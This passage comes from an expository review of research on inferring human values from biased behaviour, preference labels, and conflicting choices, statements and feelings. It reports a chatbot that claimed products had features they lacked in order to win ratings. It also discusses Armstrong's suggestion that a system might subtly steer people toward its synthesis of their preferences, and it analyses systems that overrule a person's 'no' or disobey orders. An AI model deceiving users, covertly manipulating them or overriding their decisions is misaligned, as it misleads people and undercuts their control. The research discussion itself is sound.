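Without the near-optimal start, Algorithm 2 learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet one such version predicted the unbiased person's moves in new mazes better than the full algorithm did (72% correct, compared with 64%). Developers who checked only predictions would have chosen that version, even though the values it inferred were useless.

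Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases, because an exact planner scored 98% on the unbiased person and their algorithms scored about 87%. That comparison favours the exact planner, whose assumption was true of that person. Averaged over all twelve people, the exact planner did worse than both algorithms, but it scored at least 96% on four of the five people with a bias and no noise. Most people in these mazes eventually reached the best square whatever their bias, and once a system has identified that square, it needs to learn little else. There are fewer such clues in real life, where the smoker, for example, may never reach the outcome she wants.

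### When an irrational person reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by altering one part of the planning calculation at a time, such as the discount rate or the probabilities of different outcomes. They used simulations because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check the answers against.

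In small random environments, an observer who knew a person's bias could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of seven of the eight kinds of bias, each for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer tried to infer which of four reward functions she had, which differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swing off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four equally likely reward functions to two.

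Noise can help us infer values for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person picks the better option whether it is better by one unit or by ten. A noisily rational person picks the worse option more often when the gap is small, so we can estimate the gap from how often she does so.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased behaviour as noisily rational, their conclusions were often worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

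An observer with a rough model of the right bias usually inferred values better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This was often true even when the observer got the strength of the bias wrong or confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

### How small errors can grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a planner has to be and proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

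The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any set of observations, there is a possible true planner that almost matches the assumed one in every situation and for every reward function, yet leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. In the proof, the two planners differ only at the exact actions the observer saw. People's mistakes are unlikely to follow this pattern, which would be like a driver favouring an angle of exactly 10.00 degrees but not 9.99 or 10.01.

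The encouraging result excludes such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the reward of an option someone already prefers never makes her switch to another. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error of the assumed planner

The planner's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed probabilities of her actions are from the true ones. The constant c describes how sharply those probabilities respond to changes in the reward function. Halving the planner's error halves the bound, but a small c can make the bound too loose to be useful.

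Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption. In their tests on grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, however, small errors in the planner did not cause large errors in the reward function, including when the demonstrations came from real people. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' poor results with noisy rationality, because treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational is not a small error.

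Both theorems also assume that an observer with the right planner could identify a unique reward function from the data. They therefore describe what happens when a planner is nearly right, but don't help in finding such a planner.

### Judging a clip by its shortfall

A wrong model of the person can also lead developers to misread preference labels. When people compare two clips of a robot, developers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first clip ends just before the impact, it has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the second.

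When actions have predictable results, the formula is

shortfall of a clip = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. The probability of preferring a clip then depends on the difference in shortfall:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(shortfall of B − shortfall of A)))

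Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination, each step has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 50, so the starting position is worth 40. In clip A the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. Clip A ends at a position worth 42, which gives a shortfall of 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0. Clip B ends at a position worth 38, which gives a shortfall of 4. The new model therefore predicts that people prefer A about 98% of the time.

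When chance affects the outcome, the model scores each action by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by shortfall, unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This works because clips with no mistakes have zero shortfall and so rank above all others, showing which actions are optimal in every position.

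Labels based on total reward do not always contain this information. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the van's reward per step from -1 to 1, which makes driving around forever the best policy. But it raises the totals for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the labels stay the same. These labels can also be insufficient when they contain no noise. If a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize, it is worth taking when the prize is 11 but not when it is 9. In both cases, people who judge by total reward rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their labels don't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

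The proof doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because it assumes from the start that people prefer clips with smaller shortfalls. To test that assumption, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. On average, the total-reward model gave about 54% probability to the choice people actually made, and the shortfall model gave about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published prediction losses.)

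The shortfall model is a real but modest improvement. With small sets of labels, it more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving, but with large sets both models always did. The researchers excluded people who understood the game poorly, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. People judging an unfamiliar task may be much worse at recognising good decisions.

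### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers could also change how people judge so that their labels fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, revised April 2026). They displayed each clip's total reward or shortfall, trained people to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question. When rewording it, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements by total reward, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements by shortfall.

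| What the researchers changed | Labels closer to total reward? | Labels closer to shortfall? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to another game | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | Yes, slightly | No statistically significant change |

The groups who saw the numbers had about 40 people each, and the others had only nine or ten. The researchers suspect that calculating shortfall and then learning a second game tired people out. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people significantly towards judging by shortfall.

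Most of the changes also improved the reward functions learned from the labels. One exception was training people to judge by total reward in the same game. Their labels fitted the model better, but the learned reward function performed worse. The researchers attribute this to the information missing from such labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers taught everyone the rewards and could check the results against them. But showing people a number calculated from those rewards gives them part of the answer, and the researchers present this only as a proof of concept.

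Nobody could make that check for a person's own values. Suppose the smoker compares an evening with cigarettes to an evening without. She may honestly pick the first when asked which had the better immediate outcomes, and the second when asked which reflected better decision-making. Rewording the question improves the evidence if the system knows which question she answered and interprets her answer accordingly, but it doesn't establish which answer expresses her values.

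Another risk of training is that people may apply the rule they practised even where they would otherwise disagree with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people already adjust their labels when they believe they are teaching a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil norms they approve of. One way to reduce the risk is to collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions, as they suggest for future work. For example, a person could judge that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but that buying the ticket was unwise.

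### People who are still learning what they like

In the cases so far, the person knows what she wants, even if she fails to get it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who is still finding out, such as a user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Her early choices reflect curiosity as much as taste.

If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero, he can recommend films well by guessing that her most recent choice is her favourite. Over any number of rounds, the total shortfall of his guesses is at most one unit more than the limit he assumed for hers.

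If she remains noisily rational, he can also rank the other genres by counting how often she chooses each. Suppose that in the long run she chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the noisy-rationality formula puts thrillers about 0.7 units above comedies and comedies about 1.1 units above documentaries. He still has to know β to calculate these gaps. Her early experiments distort the counts, but the distortion shrinks as her estimates of what she enjoys become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this counting strategy to prove their error bound, but they can only conjecture how closely an observer could match her choice probabilities.

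Both strategies assume that her learning succeeds. A smoker who has never gone more than three days without a cigarette knows what withdrawal is like, but not what life is like a year after quitting. She could keep choosing cigarettes because she never discovers the better option, and an observer who assumes that she has learned would mistake her lack of experience for a preference for smoking.

### Judging with part of the situation hidden

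Someone who compares two clips of a system's behavior doesn't see what happens after they end. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people guess the rest from their beliefs about how capable the system is. For example, a short road along a cliff is better than a longer road inland only if the car drives perfectly. Someone who overrates the car may therefore teach it to take the cliff road when it can't do so safely.

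The model replaces the best possible policy in the shortfall calculation with the policy the judge expects the system to follow. In a human study, changing what people believed about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, labels from judges who assumed the system would behave perfectly often produced worse results than labels from judges with more realistic expectations.

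They also prove an upper limit on the damage in a simple case. If a judge is wrong by δ about the value of one action, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could reduce that reward by up to 10 units. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the system follows all of them.

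The same problem affects advice to the smoker. Her friend may think a party is a good idea if he expects her to refuse cigarettes there, and a bad idea if he expects her to smoke. If he advises against going, a system that has only his advice can't determine whether he disapproves of parties or expects her to smoke.

Sometimes the learning system lacks information about the person. Her goals, beliefs and mood affect what would help her, but a chatbot has only her messages. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a system that estimates these hidden factors from a conversation and then learns a reward function from preference labels. If the smoker writes "I'm fine" on two evenings, her earlier messages may show that she was content on one and craving a cigarette on the other. A system that considered only the latest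 message would treat the two evenings the same.

But the system needs a model of how her situation changes, and errors in that model affect its estimate after every message. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the accumulated error stays bounded if a quantity α, which measures how strongly old errors persist, is below 1. Their bound can grow to 1 ÷ (1 − α) times its size after one step, which is twice that size when α = 0.5 and ten times when α = 0.9. More preference labels reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a wrong model of the hidden situation.

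### How each method escapes the impossibility result

All these methods work by excluding most of the explanations that the theorem allows. They differ in which explanations they exclude and in how excluding them could go wrong.

| Method | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inference (Evans and colleagues) | All mistakes come from a short list of biases, plus noise | The person has a bias that is not on the list |
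| Algorithm 1 (Shah and colleagues) | People plan alike in similar tasks, and some of their goals are known | Somebody has misjudged those goals |
| Algorithm 2 (Shah and colleagues) | People plan alike in similar tasks, and nearly optimally | A strong weakness looks like a value |
| Shortfall model (Knox and colleagues) | People recognise better decisions and tend to prefer them | The task is unfamiliar to the judge |
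| Influencing judges (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Training changes how people express their values, but not the values | People adopt the rule they were taught |
| Learning from learners (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | People's choices come to reflect what serves them | They never try the better option |
| Belief-based model (Dandekar and colleagues) | Labels depend on values and on beliefs about the system | Those beliefs are unknown |
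| Hidden situations (Zolnouri and Cayci) | Labels are noisily rational, and the model of the situation is nearly right | People make systematic mistakes in their labels |

Observing more behaviour would expose some of these failures. For instance, a planner that can't account for the smoker's detours will predict them badly. But more observations wouldn't expose a planner that predicts her behaviour perfectly and attributes the wrong values to her. Algorithm 1 comes closest to an independent check, because it compares behaviour with known goals. In the simulations, the researchers chose those goals themselves. For a real smoker, someone would have to work them out from what she says and how she seems to feel, and any mistake would affect the planner and every value the system later inferred with it.

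## When choices, statements and feelings disagree

Anyone working out the smoker's goals has to decide what to do when her purchases, words and feelings conflict. Armstrong adds a fourth source of evidence, idealised reflection, which is what the smoker would conclude about her values if she knew more and could think for much longer. In one version, simulated people in an ideal environment work out what humans value and report back.

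### A town with two kinds of weather

Armstrong thinks the four sources measure different things and agree only because everyday life has limited variety. People who regret something usually complain about it and avoid doing it again, so their feelings, words and choices match. He compares the sources to weather instruments in a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together there, so any one of them is enough to tell which kind of day it is. If the town starts to get rain or calm, cloudy days, the instruments no longer agree.

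Powerful AI could put people in situations where their choices, statements and feelings no longer agree. Some of these situations would be welcome, such as a world without absolute poverty. If someone there chose one thing, asked for another and regretted both, Armstrong thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of the three to follow. Because they disagree, there would be little reason to think that any of them still tracked her values. Picking the one that best matches her values would require a theory of what values are.

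Choices, statements and feelings also conflict in ordinary life, as Armstrong acknowledges. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, so their play was misleading evidence of how well they could plan or what they wanted. People don't expect candour about values in a courtroom. They cope by making exceptions for situations where they know the evidence is unreliable, such as when someone expresses regret out of politeness.

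Armstrong doubts that developers could build a system out of such exceptions. People can often sense when a statement is insincere, but they can't write down a rule for it. They also disagree about the exceptions. Some economists deny that mental illness exists, so they would see a preference where a psychiatrist sees a symptom. And people's judgements about exceptions are themselves biased and inconsistent, so the system would need further exceptions to correct for those errors. Relying on the people with the best judgement doesn't help much, because somebody still has to decide who they are.

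A trained model can now learn to detect insincerity from examples, without a written rule, which weakens the first objection. But the examples come from familiar situations, and Armstrong worries mainly about unfamiliar ones.

### Leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves

A commenter objected that idealised reflection deserves more trust than the other three sources. The commenter argued that if simulated people did their best to work out what humans value, their answer should bear some relation to the truth, and if it didn't, it was hard to see how anyone could do better.

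Armstrong replied that we can already describe ways for the process to fail. Social pressure could push the group towards a bad conclusion, or the strange environment could warp its members. He argued that a procedure can't define human values if we know how it could get them wrong. The response was that the simulated people could also foresee any failure we can, and prevent it by isolating part of the process, inspecting it from outside and repairing it.

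Armstrong thought this was useful but not enough, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust the simulated people to notice them before they had changed too much to care. Including more people would make it more likely that somebody noticed, but would also make the social dynamics riskier. He added that we understand the pressures on us better than those on simulated people, and agree more with our present values than with the ones they might end up with. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical problems for later.

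However, Armstrong's argument from foreseeable failures would count against any procedure, including the one he later proposed, because critics can describe ways for any of them to fail. It is more useful to ask which procedure has flaws that people can find and repair in time.

### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong's own proposal starts with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within a mental model that holds everything else fixed, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". The smoker might have one partial preference for relief over craving and another for being a non-smoker over being a smoker. A system would collect these preferences, weight each by its strength, and combine them into a single reward function for that person at that time. It would also collect her preferences about her other preferences, called meta-preferences,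 and use them to adjust the weights. Armstrong put the chance of reaching safe AI this way at 10% or a little more.

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tries the procedure on a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot has three main preferences about where a red cube should go:

- The red bin is better than the blue bin (weight 20).
- The red bin is better than the floor (weight 12).
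- The floor is better than the blue bin (weight 12).

These don't quite fit together, because two steps of 12 make 24 and the direct comparison says 20. Simply adding the preferences up would count the direct comparison as a further reason to widen the gap, although the two steps already imply it. Armstrong's *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* instead looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible:

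total = the sum, over all preferences, of weight × (gap in value − weight)²

Each preference pulls the gap between its two options towards its own weight, and stronger preferences pull harder. If the floor is worth 0, the red bin is worth 10.46 and the blue bin −10.46. The gap of about 20.9 is a compromise between 20 and 24. The robot's preferences about eggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, so putting an egg in the correct bin is worth only 8.60.

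The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This moves each weight one unit towards equality, to 19, 11 and 11 for cubes and 18, 10 and 10 for eggs. The values become about 9.84 and 9.22. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

Suppose the smoker's craving favours buying cigarettes with a weight of 6, and her wish to be a non-smoker favours leaving the shop with a weight of 5. When two preferences conflict over the same pair of options, the rule subtracts one weight from the other, so buying wins by 1. If she also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that her cravings should count for less, the craving's weight falls to 4 and leaving wins by 1. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 0.5, the craving's weight would fall to 5.5 and buying would still win.

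The answer therefore depends on measuring the weights accurately. Armstrong would estimate them partly by asking short hypothetical questions in many different wordings, which averages out random errors. But a commenter pointed out that people also have systematic trouble with surveys, and may not know it. For example, they struggle to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others. Each weight also represents both how much better one option is and how much the person cares about getting the comparison right. Armstrong thinks these two are generally correlated in humans, but offers no measurements.

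The procedure also needs default rules for gaps in the person's preferences, and these can produce strange results. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. Armstrong's default gives unconnected groups of situations the same average value. This gives an egg near the start of the belt a positive value, although the robot has no reason to want it there. A second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, happens to fix this, but a real person might have no meta-preference that does.

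People might also reject the values a system infers for them. Armstrong expected people to object to a machine telling them their true preferences, and suggested that a safe system might subtly steer them towards accepting its synthesis of those preferences. A commenter replied that people who discovered the steering would trust the system less and rebel more. A more open approach is to show people where their choices, statements and feelings conflict and let them decide what to change.

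### Correcting the choice or the principle

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six standard rules of rational choice, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries, and asked whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. About 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted rules that said the opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", so people weren't just agreeing with everything.

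The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. People broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time.

Finally, people whose choices had broken a rule they accepted saw the rule and those choices side by side. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of their answers could determine their pay.

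| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you didn't pick changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
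| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of a principle are mistakes by people's own standards. When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a principle, they usually kept the principle and changed the choice. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, perhaps partly because they were tired or didn't understand the explanation.

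Their online follow-up with 500 people, however, tested only the rule about mixing lotteries, and people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule as often as to fit the rule itself (in 31% of violations). At least some of these changes must therefore reflect confusion or a habit of going along with rules.

Two studies from 2026 are less favourable to the rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a 451-person replication on the rule about removing an option. They confirm that people want to follow the rules, but they find evidence for only two of the six that people regard violations as mistakes. Those two are the rule about removing an option and the rule about A, B and C. They suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

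Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the absurd opposite rules may have made the standard ones look better than they are. They left the opposites out, tested four rules, and let everyone revise everything, including people who had not accepted a rule at first. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one of them, a random draw decides between four outcomes:

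| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only a 58% chance, so the rule about better chances favours the first. But someone who takes the first and gets the last outcome wins nothing and knows that she would have won €30 with the second. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at different stakes, 42% of people chose the second. Avoiding regret is a plausible reason, and whether it is a good one is a question about values.

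About a quarter of the cases in this study were violations with a clear interpretation. Nearly 70% of those were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and in the end did not accept it, and the rest were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one about better chances. This includes the rule about A, B and C, where Bayle and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The lotteries used probably explain much of the difference, since people have more reason to stand by a choice that spares them regret.

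Both teams selected their lotteries to produce violations, so the 47% and 70% figures don't estimate how often people's everyday choices are mistakes. But the results count against a system that always favors the principles people accept over their choices, or the reverse, because people stand by many choices that violate those principles and would like to correct many others.

### Clicks, coins and votes

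Choices and statements also conflict when people read the news, though often only slightly for their main interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated preferences of 698 users of a news service with their clicks. The stated preferences missed much of the variety in what people read, but the category a user clicked most was among her stated preferences 77% of the time. This fits Armstrong's claim that the sources roughly agree in familiar situations.

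The gap is clearer for political posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react to or linger on them. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

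Twitter users liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. So if time spent reveals preference, people prefer a feed whose political content they say they would rather not have.

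Following what people said they wanted would also have had a drawback, because stated preferences can be biased just as clicks can. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side.

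The size of the gap between what people say they want and what they choose can depend on how researchers measure it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and were told to react instinctively. They also divided ten coins among kinds of content to show what they wanted in their feeds. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This is a good way to find people with a conflict to discuss, but the time limit and instructions probably produce more impulsive clicks than ordinary browsing at home.

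Two measurements can also differ because one cannot detect the effect being studied. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on votes. A vote compares two answers, so it can't register a delay that slows both. Anyone who looked only at votes would conclude that visitors don't mind waiting.

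### Ratings before and after the outcome

A chatbot's answer can seem good until someone acts on it. In the human study in *RLHS*, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot trained either on immediate feedback or on simulated hindsight. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

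| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed between chatbots, although one chatbot left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Its first ratings had no significant relation to how well the purchase served the shopper. Training had made it sound helpful, for instance by claiming that products had features they lacked.

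The later rating is clearly better evidence here because the shoppers had learned a relevant fact, and the researchers had assigned the shoppers' goals and could check the results. A judgement isn't better just because it comes later. The smoker learns little about cigarettes between Monday morning and Monday evening. Her craving has gone by the evening, so trusting her later judgement more means assuming that she judges better without the craving. People can also look back on a sensible decision and judge it unfairly because it turned out badly.

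Real conversations show a similar pattern, but less conclusively. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

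Some users sent personal messages that the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases show that the same kind of help can lead to both approval and regret, but Sharma and colleagues don't estimate how often that happens, and most users don't come back to report how things went. The researchers also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case some of the users who gave them may never regret deferring.

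### Are there stable values to find?

The conflicts so far could all arise because a person has definite values and some of the evidence about them is wrong. But many psychologists think that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking influences the result. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a likely small win over a bet with an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet. The anchoring experiments also support this view, as do cases where people defend a choice they never made.

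In *simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong describes asking himself whether firefighters should risk their lives to save a valuable artefact from a burning cathedral. He had no ready answer. He considered that firefighters accept such risks, that they are probably young, and that millions would enjoy the cathedral without the artefact, and decided that the artefact wasn't worth saving. If he had thought of different considerations, he might have reached a different conclusion.

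*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats preferences as something people build from their values and reasons for acting, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. Some values may also have no common scale. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may not rank either above the other or regard them as equal. A reward function would still rank the two or treat them as equal. If a questionnaire forces the person to pick, the system will record a preference that the question helped create.

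For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. They would align a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected, and other systems with the standards of their own roles. This avoids the need to rank everything a person cares about. But a good assistant still has to work out what the smoker wants when she asks for help, and the people negotiating the standards would bring their own conflicting choices and statements.

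*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen how he or she behaves around scorpions. He can predict this because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone cares about, such as health. On his account, people value many things for what they lead to, and this structure makes their values predictable even in situations that nobody has faced before. As a formula,

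value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the sum of the differences it makes to other things the person values

Suppose Miriam would give up 100 units to avoid flu, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 units to her, even if she gets no other benefit from it. If a system infers from her injection only that she likes being vaccinated, it misses her wish to avoid flu. Including that wish in its model of her would let it predict that she would also like a cheap pill that works as well.

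Both sides complain that a bare ranking leaves out why people want things. Their views are also partly compatible, because preferences that people construct on the spot can still be predictable if they construct them from stable ingredients. The two sides disagree about whether those ingredients always combine into a single value. de Font-Reaulx gives each outcome a single number and cites neuroscience research that he thinks overwhelmingly supports a common currency of value in the brain. But his examples, such as the scorpion, are easy ones, where nearly everything the person cares about favours the same choice. His structure would be harder to use for the cathedral, where the answer depends on how much an artefact is worth compared with a life. If people make different trade-offs depending on how someone asks, knowing the structure of their values will not show which trade-off is right.

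He also leaves open whether a system should help someone to smoke if that person values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Under Armstrong's method, it would not. In Armstrong's example, a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The system would count happiness and respect as what he wants, and would steer him away if he was deluded about the relationship. But the woman who bought a packet on Monday already knows that smoking is bad for her. Correcting her beliefs would change little, and the system would still have to decide how to weigh the relief she wanted at the counter against the wish she had on Sunday.

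## When a system should follow an imperfect human judgement

Suppose a system has weighed the smoker's choices, words and feelings as well as it can, and is deciding whether to sign her up for a stop-smoking course. It estimates a 60% chance that the course would benefit her by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10 units, through wasted money, misery and another failed attempt. Doing nothing is worth 0. The system asks her, and she says no. It could obey her, ignore her, or treat her answer as evidence about whether the course would help.

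### One answer from a fallible judge

Ignoring her means signing her up whatever she says, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she judges the course correctly with probability q, obeying her is worth

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

The first term covers the good courses she accepts, and the second covers the bad ones she accepts by mistake. Obeying her is better than ignoring her only when q is above 0.6. If she is right 55% of the time, she does better than chance, but obeying her is worth only 1.5.

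A system that weighs her answer uses Bayes's rule. At q = 0.55, her "no" lowers the chance that the course is good from 60% to 55%, so the system still signs her up. At q = 0.8, her "no" lowers it to 27%, so the system does not sign her up.

| q | Ignore her | Obey her | Weigh her answer | What weighing does after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Signs her up |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Signs her up |
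| 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Does nothing |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Does nothing |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Does nothing |

Weighing never does worse than the alternatives if q and the 60% are both right. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a system that favours acting should follow her "no" only if her reliability exceeds its confidence. A system with 95% confidence would therefore overrule anyone who is right less than 95% of the time. Several people's answers can be combined, however, and at q = 0.55, three independent people saying no would be enough to change the decision of a system with 60% confidence, while two would not.

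How accurate the judge must be also depends on the stakes. If a bad course would leave her 30 units worse off instead of 10, the system should follow a "no" from any judge who is right more than a third of the time, but a "yes" only from one who is right more than two thirds of the time.

### Disobeying an order to serve the person who gave it

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared obeying orders with weighing them over many rounds. In each round, a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both have the same reward function, which puts weights on features of each action, such as its price or speed, but only the person knows it. She is noisily rational, so she usually orders something good but sometimes makes a mistake.

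An obedient robot carries out every order, including the mistaken ones. Another kind of robot estimates the person's weights from all her orders so far and does whatever is best under that estimate. Because her mistakes are random, they largely cancel out, and the robot can disregard an order that doesn't fit the rest. Milli and colleagues proved that the ideal version, which averages over all plausible weights using Bayes's rule, never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. The worse her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the gain takes longer to appear because bad orders are also poor evidence of what she wants.

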